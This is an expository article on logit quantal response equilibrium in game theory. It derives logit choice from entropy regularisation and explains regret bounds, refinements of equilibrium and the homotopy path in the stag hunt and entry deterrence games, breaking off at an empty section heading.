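# Logit quantal response equilibrium, entropy regularisation and barrier homotopies in extensive games

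## Extensive games and the equilibria to be computed

Logit quantal response equilibrium is a concept in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several people choose. It describes players who tend to choose better actions but do not always take the best one. A number called the precision sets how strongly they favour better actions. At zero they choose at random, and as it grows their behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone. The concept started as a model of imperfect rationality, but it can also be used to compute a Nash equilibrium by starting from random play, where the solution is obvious, and tracking the solution as the precision gradually increases.

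A homotopy is a continuous deformation of an easy problem into a hard one. Rewarding players for randomness, measured by Shannon entropy, gives the logit homotopy, while rewarding them with the logarithms of their own choice probabilities, known in optimisation as a barrier, gives a different one. Both need some care in extensive games, where play runs through a tree of moves and players may not see everything that happened before their turn.

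### Best responses, regret and Nash equilibrium

Two hunters simultaneously choose between Stag and Hare. Stag gives a hunter a payoff of 4 if the other also chooses it and 0 otherwise. Hare gives 3 whatever the other does. Each hunter's pure strategies are Stag and Hare. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each pure strategy, and a profile lists one strategy for every player.

A best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff against the other players' strategies. If the other hunter chooses Stag with probability p, the expected payoff is 4p from Stag and 3 from Hare. Hare is the best response when p is below 3/4, and Stag is when p is above it. When p is exactly 3/4, every mixture of the two is a best response.

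In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others. The stag hunt has three: both hunters choose Stag, both choose Hare, or each chooses Stag with probability 3/4 and expects a payoff of 3. In the third, each hunter's probabilities make the other indifferent between Stag and Hare. Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every finite game has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies.

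Regret measures how far a profile σ falls short of equilibrium. It is the most that any player could gain by deviating, which is the largest value of uᵢ(s, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ) over all players i and pure strategies s. Here uᵢ is player i's expected payoff and σ₋ᵢ is the other players' part of σ. If both hunters toss a fair coin, each expects 2.5 and could get 3 by switching to Hare, so the regret is 0.5. A profile is a Nash equilibrium exactly when its regret is zero, so anyone can check an algorithm's answer without knowing the equilibria in advance.

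### Games in the form of a tree

In the second game, the players move in sequence. An entrant chooses Out, for a payoff of 1, or In. After In, an incumbent firm either accommodates (entrant 1.5, incumbent 1) or fights (entrant −2.5, incumbent 0). After Out, the incumbent keeps a fixed profit, whose size does not affect the calculations because the incumbent cannot change it. Entry deterrence is a stock example, which Rasmusen (2005) uses in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information* to illustrate perfectness, a stricter version of Nash equilibrium that accounts for the order of moves.

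An information set is a set of nodes in the tree that a player cannot tell apart when it is their turn to move. The incumbent sees the entry happen, so its only information set contains a single node. The stag hunt can also be drawn as a tree in which one hunter chooses first. The two nodes that follow form one information set for the second hunter, who does not know the first hunter's choice, so the game is equivalent to one in which they choose at the same time.

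A player with perfect recall never forgets what they observed or did earlier. In the game tree, this means that the paths from the root to the nodes in any one of the player's information sets all contain the same sequence of that player's earlier information sets and actions. All players have perfect recall in the games considered from here on.

A player using a mixed strategy randomly draws a plan for the whole tree before play starts, while a player using a behaviour strategy randomises separately at each information set. In *Game Theory Explorer*, a guide to their equilibrium software, Savani and von Stengel (2014) restate Kuhn's 1953 theorem that a player with perfect recall can replace any mixed strategy with an equivalent behaviour strategy.

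The reach probability of an information set is the probability that play arrives there. Cao and Dang (2025), in *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium*, compute it by multiplying the probabilities of all moves, including chance moves, on the path to each node in the set and summing the results. If the entrant chooses In with probability q, the incumbent's information set has reach probability q. Most peculiarities of extensive games arise because reach probabilities can be zero.

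### Three ways to write the same tree

An algorithm needs a set of unknowns, and there are three standard choices. A slightly longer entry game shows how they differ. After the incumbent accommodates, the entrant moves again and either settles for the old payoffs (1.5, 1) or starts a price war with payoffs (0, −1).

The normal form treats each complete plan as a single strategy. The entrant has four plans, but two of them begin with Out and differ only in a second move the entrant never makes. The reduced normal form merges these two, leaving Out, In–Settle and In–War. The unknowns are the probabilities of the plans, and any method for simultaneous games applies.

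The agent form assigns each information set to a separate agent, who has the same payoffs as the player who moves there. Its unknowns are the action probabilities of a behaviour strategy. Its drawback is that agents of the same player cannot coordinate. Suppose that the incumbent accommodates, the entrant's first agent chooses Out, and the second would choose War. The first agent gets 1 from Out and would get 0 from In. The second agent's choice does not affect the payoffs, because play never reaches its information set. No agent gains by deviating, so the profile is a Nash equilibrium of the agent form. It is not a Nash equilibrium of the original game, because the entrant would earn 1.5 by changing both moves together.

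Behaviour strategies also complicate the algebra. The probability of ending at In–Accommodate–Settle contains the product of two of the entrant's probabilities, so the entrant's expected payoff is not linear in those probabilities. Farina (2023), in *Computation of Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum extensive-form games*, lists the resulting nonconvexity as the main drawback of behaviour strategies.

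Von Stengel (1996), in *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies*, proposed the sequence form, which turns the product into a variable of its own. (Romanovskii had derived an equivalent construction in 1962, which the English-speaking literature long overlooked, as von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman (2002) acknowledge in *Computing normal form perfect equilibria for extensive two-person games*.) The unknowns are weights on sequences of a player's own actions, starting from the empty sequence ∅. For the entrant in the longer game they satisfy:

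- x(∅) = 1
- x(Out) + x(In) = x(∅)
- x(In, Settle) + x(In, War) = x(In)

No weight may be negative. A list of weights that meets these conditions is called a realisation plan. Each weight is the player's own contribution to the probability of reaching a point in the tree, excluding chance and the other players' moves. Expected payoff is linear in each player's own weights. The behaviour strategy can be recovered by division. For example, the probability of Settle after In is x(In, Settle)/x(In). When x(In) is zero, this ratio is undefined and the realisation plan does not determine the second move.

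The main reason for the change of variables is that it makes the problem smaller. Suppose a chance move deals a player one of ten signals, and the player answers each with one of two actions. The ten information sets are parallel, meaning that no action at one of them leads to another, so the reduced normal form merges no plans. The player has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 plans but only 20 action sequences, plus the empty one, whose weight is fixed at 1. In general, the number of full plans is the product of the numbers of actions at a player's information sets, and the number of sequences is their sum plus one (Hou, Cao and colleagues, 2026, *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria*).

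| Form | Unknowns | Count for ten parallel two-action sets | Payoff in the player's own unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced normal form | a probability for each plan | 1,024 | linear |
| Agent form | a probability for each action | 20 | contains products if the player moves twice on a path |
| Sequence form | a weight for each action sequence | 20 | linear |

With parallel information sets, the last two lists coincide because no sequence contains more than one action. They differ only when a player moves again after an earlier move. Even in small games, a player can have far more plans than sequences. In a simplified poker game due to Kuhn, which von Stengel cites in *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form*, a player has 13 information sets and 8,192 plans. With two actions at each set, the player has 27 sequences.

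### Equilibria that rest on empty threats

In the short entry game, let f be the probability that the incumbent fights. The entrant expects 1.5 − 4f from In and 1 from Out, so In is better when f is below 1/8. If the entrant comes in with any positive probability, the incumbent strictly prefers to accommodate, so f is zero and the entrant strictly prefers In. This gives one equilibrium, (In, Accommodate). If the entrant stays out, the incumbent's choice does not affect either player's payoff, so Out is part of an equilibrium for every f from 1/8 to 1. The set of Nash equilibria therefore consists of a single point and a line segment.

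The equilibria on the segment depend on a threat that the incumbent would not want to carry out. Accommodate weakly dominates Fight, since it gives the incumbent 1 more if the entrant enters and the same payoff otherwise. Fight can still be part of a Nash equilibrium in which the entrant stays out. Regret does not reveal the problem, because it multiplies the incumbent's loss of 1 by a reach probability of zero.

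Segments of this kind are normal in extensive games. Von Stengel and colleagues call the degeneracy intrinsic, because equilibrium conditions do not determine behaviour at information sets that play never reaches. Hou (2026), in *Two Sequence-Form Interior-Point Differentiable Path-Following Method to Compute Nash Equilibria*, works out all the equilibria of a game in which each of two players has two information sets with two actions. On one segment of equilibria, player 1 earns 11 and player 2 puts probability of at least 1/12 on a certain move at an unreached information set. In two isolated mixed equilibria, player 1 earns only 4.

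Refinements are stricter definitions of equilibrium that discard some Nash equilibria. A subgame is a part of the tree that starts at a single node and does not cut through any information set. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a profile that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. The incumbent's decision is itself a subgame in which Fight is not optimal, so only (In, Accommodate) is subgame perfect.

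This definition fails after a small change to the game. Suppose the entrant can come in with either of two products, with the same payoffs as before, and the incumbent cannot see which. The incumbent's information set then has two nodes, so no subgame starts at either, and (Out, Fight) is subgame perfect even though Fight is the worse action at both. Selten, who had introduced subgame perfection, conceded in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975) that it did not remove every difficulty with unreached parts of a game.

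Sequential equilibrium, due to Kreps and Wilson, deals with the two-product case by adding beliefs. A belief is a probability distribution over the nodes of an information set, and the definition has two requirements:

- **Sequential rationality.** At every information set, including those that play never reaches, the player's strategy from there on is optimal given the beliefs and the other players' strategies.
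- **Consistency.** The strategies and beliefs are together the limit of a sequence of fully mixed strategies, in which every action has positive probability, and of the beliefs that Bayes' rule derives from them.

No belief about the product makes Fight optimal, so (Out, Fight) fails. Cao and Dang prove that with consistent beliefs it is enough to check optimality at one information set at a time, holding the player's other moves fixed. This removes the coordination problem of the agent form, provided each agent compares payoffs conditional on play having reached its information set. In the earlier example, the entrant's second agent would then see that Settle yields 1.5 and War yields 0.

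Normal-form perfect equilibrium applies to complete plans instead. It is a limit, as ε goes to zero, of fully mixed profiles in which any plan with a lower payoff than some other plan has probability at most ε. In the short entry game, a fully mixed entrant comes in with some probability q > 0, so Accommodate's payoff exceeds Fight's by q, and Fight has probability at most ε. Once ε is below 1/8, In has a higher payoff than Out. The limit is again (In, Accommodate). For two-player games, von Stengel and colleagues take a simpler test from van Damme, which says that the normal-form perfect equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria in which neither player uses a dominated strategy.

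The refinements agree in this game, but not in general. In the longer entry game, Fight is no longer dominated, because it does better than Accommodate against an entrant who plans In–War. If the entrant's rare mistakes go to In–War more often than to In–Settle, fighting is the incumbent's best response, and (Out, Fight) is normal-form perfect. It is not subgame perfect, and therefore not sequential, because an entrant who reached the last move would settle. A sequential equilibrium can also fail to be normal-form perfect. If two players simultaneously choose X or Y, and each earns 1 if both choose X and 0 otherwise, then both choosing Y is a sequential equilibrium, but it is not normal-form perfect because Y is weakly dominated. An algorithm guaranteed to find an equilibrium satisfying one refinement may therefore find one that fails the other.

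### Why best responses give nothing smooth to follow

An equilibrium is easy to check but much harder to find. If players keep switching to best responses until no one changes, the process may never end. In the stag hunt, if one hunter starts on Stag and the other on Hare, and both switch to a best response simultaneously, they swap actions forever. The procedure would also miss the mixed equilibrium from almost any start, since a best response is pure unless the other hunter's probability is exactly 3/4.

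Another approach is to guess which pure strategies have positive probability and solve for the mixture that makes each player indifferent among them. In the stag hunt there are nine combinations to try. The player with 1,024 plans has 2¹⁰²⁴ − 1 possible sets of plans. Cleverer enumeration helps, but Savani and von Stengel put the practical limit of the methods they used at 25 to 30 pure strategies per player. They also note that deciding whether a two-player game has more than one equilibrium is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method for it is known.

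Numerical methods would normally use derivatives here, but the derivatives of best responses provide little information. A hunter's best-response probability of Stag is 0 when the other's probability p is below 3/4, and jumps to 1 above it. The slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so it doesn't show where the jump is. The entry game has a similar jump at f = 1/8, and another for the incumbent at q = 0, on the boundary of the set of strategies.

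Lemke and Howson's 1964 algorithm handles the jumps in two-player games by following a path of straight segments that changes direction whenever a strategy comes into use or drops out. Later authors extended the idea to more players, but Hou attributes the slow convergence of these methods to their lack of smoothness. Under logit choice, a player's response changes smoothly with the payoffs instead of jumping, so its derivative gives the direction in which the solution moves when the problem changes slightly.

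## How an entropy bonus produces logit choice

Consider one player with m actions, and hold the other players' strategies fixed, so that the actions have expected payoffs v₁, …, vₘ. Logit choice results from adding a reward for Shannon entropy to the player's expected payoff:

H(p) = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ

Here p = (p₁, …, pₘ) lists the action probabilities, and 0 ln 0 counts as 0. Entropy is 0 when one action has probability 1, and it reaches its maximum, ln m, when all the actions are equally likely. The player now maximises

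Σⱼ pⱼvⱼ + τH(p)

over the simplex, which is the set of all lists of non-negative probabilities that sum to 1. The entropy weight τ is a positive number that converts entropy into units of payoff.

### Solving the player's problem

A maximum exists because the objective is continuous and the simplex is closed and bounded. Only one list attains it, because entropy is strictly concave. If two different lists were optimal, their half-and-half average would have an expected payoff equal to the average of theirs and an entropy greater than the average of theirs, so it would give a higher objective value than either.

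Suppose for now that every probability is positive at the maximum. Moving a little probability from one action to another must then leave the objective unchanged to first order, so all actions have the same marginal value μ:

vⱼ − τ(ln pⱼ + 1) = μ for every j

Solving for pⱼ and choosing μ so that the probabilities sum to 1 gives

pⱼ = exp(vⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(vₖ/τ)

This is the logit formula with precision λ = 1/τ. The log odds between two actions are proportional to the difference in their payoffs: ln(pⱼ/pₖ) = λ(vⱼ − vₖ). Adding a constant to every payoff therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, while doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ. With payoffs (2, 1, 0) and λ = 1, the exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

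A short calculation confirms the answer without assuming positive probabilities. Write p* for the logit probabilities and Z for the sum Σₖ exp(vₖ/τ). Then vⱼ = τ ln p*ⱼ + τ ln Z, and substituting this into the objective gives, for any p in the simplex,

Σⱼ pⱼvⱼ + τH(p) = τ ln Z − τ Σⱼ pⱼ ln(pⱼ/p*ⱼ)

The last sum is the relative entropy of p to p*, which measures how far p is from p*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p = p*. So p* is the unique maximiser, and the maximum value is τ ln Z, which equals (1/λ) ln Σⱼ exp(λvⱼ).

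This expression, known as log-sum-exp, is a smooth approximation to the largest payoff and lies between max vⱼ and max vⱼ + ln(m)/λ. Its derivative with respect to vⱼ is pⱼ. *Fenchel-Young Estimators of Perturbed Utility Models* (Lin, Yin and Liu, 2026) gives the general version: for any strictly convex penalty on the probabilities that meets a mild continuity condition, the optimal value is a differentiable function of the payoffs, and its gradient is the vector of choice probabilities.

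### Why no probability reaches zero

The derivative of −p ln p is −ln p − 1, which grows without bound as p approaches zero, so the player gives every action positive probability. Suppose an action had probability zero and the player shifted a small probability ε to it from a better action. The player would lose ε times the payoff difference and gain roughly τε ln(1/ε) from entropy. For small enough ε, the gain exceeds the loss, however bad the action is. The resulting probability can still be tiny. With payoffs (2, 1, 0) and λ = 5, the worst action is about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times less likely than the best.

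Entropy keeps every probability positive because its slope becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero, even though its value never exceeds ln m. Lin and colleagues contrast it with a quadratic penalty, which has a finite slope at zero and allows probabilities of exactly zero. For example, if the payoffs are (2, 1, 0), a player who maximises expected payoff minus half the sum of squared probabilities chooses the first action with probability 1.

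### Starting from a reference profile

Entropy favours the uniform distribution. To favour some other fully mixed distribution r, replace the bonus by a penalty on relative entropy to r:

Σⱼ pⱼvⱼ − τ Σⱼ pⱼ ln(pⱼ/rⱼ)

This is the old objective with τ ln rⱼ added to the payoff of each action j, so the same derivation gives

pⱼ = rⱼ exp(λvⱼ) / Σₖ rₖ exp(λvₖ)

and a maximum value of (1/λ) ln Σⱼ rⱼ exp(λvⱼ). At λ = 0 the formula returns r itself. When r is uniform, the penalty equals τ ln m − τH(p), which differs from the entropy bonus only by a constant (and the sign that makes one a cost and the other a reward), so the choice probabilities are the ordinary logit ones.

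The reference matters most at low precision. With r = (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) and payoffs (2, 1, 0), the probabilities at λ = 1 are about 0.408, 0.150 and 0.442, so the worst action is still the most likely. At λ = 5 the best action has probability 0.993, almost the same as with a uniform reference. In a game, the reference can still have lasting effects as λ rises, because each player's choices at low λ change the payoffs the others face.

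### From one chooser to a game

In a game, the payoffs v₁, …, vₘ depend on what the other players do, and they are choosing by the same rule. A logit equilibrium is a profile σ that is consistent with itself. For every player i and action a,

σᵢ(a) = exp(λuᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢ)) / Σ_b exp(λuᵢ(b, σ₋ᵢ))

where the sum runs over all of player i's actions b. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, introduced the general concept, of which logit is one case. They defined a quantal response equilibrium as a fixed point of a process in which players choose on the basis of relative expected payoffs and expect the others to do the same. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, describe it as replacing best responses with "better responses", because costly errors are less likely than cheap ones.

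McKelvey and Palfrey also showed that an equilibrium exists. In the logit case, expected payoffs vary continuously with the profile, and logit responses vary continuously with expected payoffs, so the map from a profile to everyone's logit responses is continuous. This map takes the set of profiles to itself, and because that set is closed, bounded and convex, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a profile that the map leaves unchanged.

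In the regularised game, each player i receives the payoff uᵢ(σ) + τH(σᵢ) instead of uᵢ(σ). When the other players' strategies are fixed, player i faces the problem solved above, so the unique best response is the logit response with λ = 1/τ. A profile is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the regularised game if and only if it is a logit equilibrium of the original game. Some papers, such as *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Non-Monotone Games over the Simplex* (2025), define quantal response equilibria as the Nash equilibria of the regularised game.

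Each player's response is unique, but the equilibrium may not be. In the stag hunt, suppose both hunters choose Stag with the same probability s. The condition becomes s = 1/(1 + exp(λ(3 − 4s))). At λ = 1, its only solution is s ≈ 0.059. At λ = 5, there are three solutions, one extremely close to 0 and the others at about 0.829 and 0.992. These three solutions lie near the three Nash equilibria. The path in λ describes how the solutions connect as λ changes.

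### How much a player could still gain

The entropy bonus makes players give up some payoff, but only a limited amount. Let v be the payoffs that player i faces in a logit equilibrium, p the player's probabilities and v* the largest payoff. The player could have chosen the best action for certain, with payoff v* and no entropy. Since p is optimal in the regularised game,

Σⱼ pⱼvⱼ + τH(p) ≥ v*

Rearranging gives v* − Σⱼ pⱼvⱼ ≤ τH(p). The left-hand side is the player's regret in the original game. With τ = 1/λ and H(p) ≤ ln m, this gives

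regret ≤ H(p)/λ ≤ ln(m)/λ

For the payoffs (2, 1, 0), the numbers are:

| Precision λ | Probabilities | Expected payoff | Regret | H(p)/λ | ln(3)/λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 1.575 | 0.425 | 0.832 | 1.099 |
| 5 | 0.9933, 0.0067, 0.00005 | 1.993 | 0.0068 | 0.0081 | 0.220 |

At λ = 5 the regret is about a thirtieth of the bound ln(3)/λ. That bound uses the entropy of a uniform choice, but a player with a clearly best action almost always chooses it. The entropy bound is much closer because it uses the entropy of the actual choice probabilities. Regret never reaches ln(m)/λ, whatever the payoffs. With two actions, for example, it is at most about 0.279/λ, while the bound is 0.693/λ.

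For a whole profile, the bound uses the player with the most actions. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (Gemp, Marris and Piliouras, 2023) gives a looser bound that sums the logarithms over all players and adds a term for profiles that only approximately satisfy the logit condition. The logarithm keeps the bound usable in large games. For example, a player with 1,024 plans has ln m ≈ 6.93, so λ = 693 guarantees that their regret is at most about 0.01. With a reference distribution r, the same argument bounds regret by ln(1/r*)/λ, where r* is the probability that r gives to a best action. Recovering a best action that r makes very unlikely may therefore require a high precision.

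If a sequence of logit equilibria converges as the entropy weight shrinks to zero, the bound implies that its regret also goes to zero. Regret is a continuous function of the profile, so the limit has zero regret and is a Nash equilibrium. Every sequence of logit equilibria has a convergent subsequence, because the set of profiles is closed and bounded. Since logit equilibria exist, this gives another proof of Nash's theorem.

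Not every Nash equilibrium is such a limit, so McKelvey and Palfrey describe the limits as a subset of the Nash equilibria. In the earlier game, two players choose X or Y and each get a payoff of 1 if both choose X, and 0 otherwise. The payoff from X is never lower than the payoff from Y, so a logit player chooses X with probability at least 1/2 at every λ. Both choosing Y is a Nash equilibrium, but no sequence of logit equilibria approaches it. Velez and Brown (2018), in *Empirical Equilibrium*, use the same game to rule out that equilibrium for any players who choose one action more often than another only when its payoff is higher.

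Two other facts about logit equilibrium don't involve this limit. Logit equilibria match the Nash equilibria of the regularised game exactly at each fixed τ. In models of learning, λ stays fixed while the number of rounds grows, and play that settles down does so at a logit equilibrium, usually with positive regret. Only a higher λ removes that regret, however long learning continues.

### Random errors in payoffs

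The logit formula is older than its use in games, and it can be derived from several different assumptions about the person choosing. In the random utility account, which McKelvey and Palfrey use for their logit specification, each action j has a payoff vⱼ plus a random error εⱼ, and the player always takes the action with the largest total. The probability pⱼ is the chance that this is action j. The error can be a part of the payoff that only the player sees, or a mistake the player makes in judging the payoff.

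Logit choice results when the errors are independent and follow the extreme value distribution, where the probability that εⱼ is at most x is exp(−exp(−λx − γ)) and γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. We can transform each total into a waiting time, Tⱼ = exp(−λ(vⱼ + εⱼ) − γ), so that the largest total has the shortest time. The probability that Tⱼ exceeds t is then exp(−t exp(λvⱼ)), so Tⱼ is distributed like the time until an alarm that goes off at a constant rate of exp(λvⱼ). When several such alarms run independently, the probability that alarm j goes off first is its rate divided by the sum of the rates, exp(λvⱼ) / Σₖ exp(λvₖ), which is the logit formula.

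The weak point is the choice of error distribution, which, as *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) observes, has no clear economic or psychological justification. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) shows that without restrictions on the errors, quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in any normal-form game, so the theory has no empirical content. In an example from Goeree and colleagues, one action pays 1 and another pays 2. The error on the better action is always 0, and the error on the worse one is +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 otherwise, which averages to zero. The player chooses the worse action 90% of the time. Goeree and colleagues reply that the standard assumption, that errors are independent and identically distributed across actions, excludes such cases. The logit version is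 stricter still, since λ is its only free parameter.

### Effort to avoid mistakes

In the control cost account, the player knows the payoffs but can slip when carrying out a choice. *Control Costs* (van Damme, 1987) studies games in which players can make mistakes less likely by taking more care, at a cost. Reversing the sign of the entropy bonus and adding a constant gives a cost of care, τ(ln m − H(p)), which is zero for a uniform choice and greatest for an entirely reliable one.

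Velez and Brown state the general condition for such a player's optimum. If f(pⱼ) is the cost attached to each probability, then

vⱼ − vₖ = f′(pⱼ) − f′(pₖ)

for every pair of actions. Setting f(p) = τp ln p gives τ ln(pⱼ/pₖ) on the right-hand side, which is the logit rule again. Strictly speaking, this function falls outside their definition, which requires a cost that falls as p rises and is infinite at p = 0. Its infinite slope at zero is enough to keep the solution in the interior. The logarithmic cost −κ ln p meets the definition exactly, but it leads to the barrier rule and not to logit.

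Mattsson and Weibull (2000), in *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes*, derived logit from the effort needed to avoid mistakes and gave axioms that single out a family of effort functions, including the one that produces logit. They note that their model, unlike random utility, normalises achieved utility for the number of alternatives. Suppose all m actions pay v. Under random utility, the player gets the best of m draws, worth v + ln(m)/λ on average, so adding identical actions appears to make the player better off. When effort is measured by relative entropy to the uniform distribution, the value is v for any m. Both models give the same choice probabilities, so choice data alone can't distinguish them.

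Whether entropy costs produce a logit equilibrium depends on what the player controls. In *Entropy control costs and entropic equilibria* (Stahl, 1990), the player chooses a strategy and, separately, a distribution of errors that takes effect with a small weight ε. The entropy cost applies only to the errors. As ε goes to zero, the limits of the equilibria are all trembling-hand perfect, also called normal-form perfect.

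### The price of information

Rational inattention puts the uncertainty in the player's knowledge. Matějka and McKay's chooser does not know the payoffs, has prior beliefs about them, and can buy any kind of information before acting. The price is proportional to the expected reduction in entropy, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions the chooser needs to ask. In the optimal strategy, the probability of action j when the true payoffs are v is

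Pⱼ(v) = Pⱼ⁰ exp(vⱼ/τ) / Σₖ Pₖ⁰ exp(vₖ/τ)

Here τ is the unit cost of information, which Matějka and McKay call λ, and Pⱼ⁰ is the probability of choosing j averaged over the payoffs the chooser thinks possible. The formula matches the one for a reference distribution because the cost of information equals τ times the average relative entropy between the choice probabilities P(v) and their average P⁰. For each v, the chooser therefore solves the reference problem with r = P⁰, but here P⁰ is part of the solution and depends on the prior beliefs and on τ.

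If the prior treats all actions alike, P⁰ is uniform and the result is ordinary logit. Suppose a person earns 1 for guessing which of two equally likely states is true, with information cost τ = 1. They guess correctly with probability e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.731. If one state instead has prior probability 0.8, the person acquires no information and always guesses that state. The other guess then has probability zero even when it would be right, whereas ordinary logit gives every action positive probability.

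Matějka and McKay's model also differs from ordinary logit in how it treats duplicate actions. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to take a train or a bus, and the bus company then paints half its buses a different colour. If all three options have equal payoffs, ordinary logit gives each a probability of 1/3, so the chance of going by bus rises to 2/3. Debreu raised this kind of objection to logit in 1960. The chooser in Matějka and McKay's model knows that the buses are identical and ignores the duplicate. In their model, adding an option can even make an existing one more likely, which no random utility model allows.

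Later papers extend the link between information costs and penalties on probabilities. *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) proves that, when the prior treats actions alike, a wider family of information costs also gives the same choices as a convex penalty on each probability. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) combines information costs with random utility by applying Matějka and McKay's theorem separately at each value of one payoff component.

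### Which random errors correspond to a penalty

Extreme value errors and an entropy bonus produce the same choice probabilities, which is one case of a general result. With those errors, the expected value of the largest total vⱼ + εⱼ is exactly (1/λ) ln Σⱼ exp(λvⱼ), the same log-sum-exp function as the optimal value with an entropy bonus. In both models the choice probabilities are the derivatives of this function with respect to the vⱼ, so they are equal.

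Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, proved that every random utility model has a matching convex penalty if the errors have a positive density everywhere and the choice probabilities vary smoothly with payoffs. The proof starts from the symmetry ∂pⱼ/∂vₖ = ∂pₖ/∂vⱼ. This holds because a small rise in the payoff of action k takes choices from action j only where the two are nearly tied for first place, and a small rise in the payoff of j takes choices from k at the same near-ties. In the logit case, both derivatives equal −λpⱼpₖ.

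This symmetry means that the choice probabilities are the gradient of some function W(v), which is the expected value of the largest total. W is convex, and the penalty comes from it by a Legendre transform:

V(p) = maxᵥ [Σⱼ pⱼvⱼ − W(v)]

Maximising Σⱼ pⱼvⱼ − V(p) then gives back the original probabilities. For the log-sum-exp function, V(p) is −H(p)/λ, the negative of the entropy bonus.

The reverse does not hold, because some convex penalties produce choices that no distribution of errors can reproduce. Hofbauer and Sandholm showed that the penalty −Σⱼ ln pⱼ, the logarithmic barrier with κ = 1, is an example when there are four or more actions. Random utility also restricts how the probabilities respond when several other payoffs rise together, and the choices produced by a convex penalty need not satisfy those restrictions. Now suppose a rule gives each action a positive weight that increases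 smoothly with that action's payoff alone, then divides each weight by the sum of the weights. Hofbauer and Sandholm also showed that if either random errors or a convex penalty of this kind can produce such a rule, the rule must be logit.

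## The path from uniform play to a Nash equilibrium

A homotopy method consists of the problem of interest, an artificial problem with an obvious solution, and a continuous transformation from one to the other (Herings and Peeters, 2006, *Homotopy methods to compute equilibria in game theory*).

The logit homotopy uses the precision λ as its parameter. At λ = 0, the only solution is uniform play. The curve of solutions that starts there is called the principal branch, and the Nash equilibrium it approaches as λ goes to infinity is called the limiting logit equilibrium.

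### The stag hunt path

Suppose the two hunters choose Stag with probabilities p and q. In a logit equilibrium, p = g(q) and q = g(p), where g(x) = 1/(1 + exp(λ(3 − 4x))). For λ > 0, g is strictly increasing. If p were larger than q, then p = g(q) would be smaller than g(p) = q, a contradiction. The same argument rules out q > p, so p = q.

With p = q, the equilibrium condition is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = λ(4p − 3)

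This is hard to solve for p but easy to solve for λ:

λ = ln(p/(1 − p)) / (4p − 3)

For p between 1/2 and 3/4, the numerator is positive and the denominator is negative, so λ would have to be negative. The solutions therefore form two separate curves, one with p at most 1/2 and the other with p above 3/4.

| Branch | p (probability of Stag) | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | 0.50 | 0 |
| Principal | 0.25 | 0.549 |
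| Principal | 0.10 | 0.845 |
| Principal | 0.01 | 1.552 |
| Second | 0.76 | 28.8 |
| Second | 0.80 | 6.93 |
| Second | 0.90 | 3.66 |
| Second | 0.925 | 3.59 |
| Second | 0.95 | 3.68 |
| Second | 0.99 | 4.79 |

On the principal branch, p falls steadily as λ rises, and the branch ends at the equilibrium where both hunters choose Hare. Against a hunter who chooses at random, Hare has an expected payoff of 3 and Stag 2, so both hunters start to favour Hare, which makes Stag even less attractive.

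The second branch exists only at higher precision, starting from a fold near λ = 3.59, where p is about 0.925. It has two arms. As λ grows, p falls towards 3/4 on one arm and rises towards 1 on the other, so the branch connects the mixed equilibrium to the one where both choose Stag. Someone who increases λ from zero never reaches this branch. Someone who knows the Stag equilibrium could start there, follow the branch as λ falls to the fold and then rises again, and find the mixed equilibrium. The software package sGameSolver can start from a known equilibrium, and its *Starting the solver at some equilibrium* also uses a stag hunt to illustrate this.

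### One solution at low precision

Every game has exactly one logit equilibrium when λ is small enough, because players who barely respond to payoffs also barely respond to changes in each other's strategies.

Let n be the number of players, and let D be the most that the other players' choices can change a player's payoff from any given action. The distance between two strategies is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of actions, and the distance between two profiles is the largest distance between any player's strategies in them. If two profiles are a distance d apart, the expected payoff of each action differs between them by at most (n − 1)Dd. A change of at most c in every payoff moves a player's logit response by at most λc/2, so the responses to the two profiles are at most λ(n − 1)Dd/2 apart.

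When λ < 2/((n − 1)D), this is smaller than d, so the map from profiles to logit responses is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two profiles closer together. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, it has exactly one fixed point, and repeatedly replacing a profile with its logit responses converges to that point. Bland and Turocy (2023) point out in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* that there is no such guarantee at higher λ.

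The argument applies to any payoffs, but the bound is conservative. In the stag hunt, n = 2 and D = 4, so the bound guarantees a unique solution for λ < 0.5. The slope of g is 4λg(1 − g), which is at most λ, so the guarantee extends to λ < 1. The solution actually remains unique until the fold near λ = 3.59.

Within the guaranteed range, the solution also changes smoothly with λ. At λ = 0, each action's probability changes at a rate of 1/m times the difference between its payoff against uniform play and the average payoff of the player's m actions. For Stag, this rate is ½ × (2 − 2.5) = −0.25.

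### A connected set in every game

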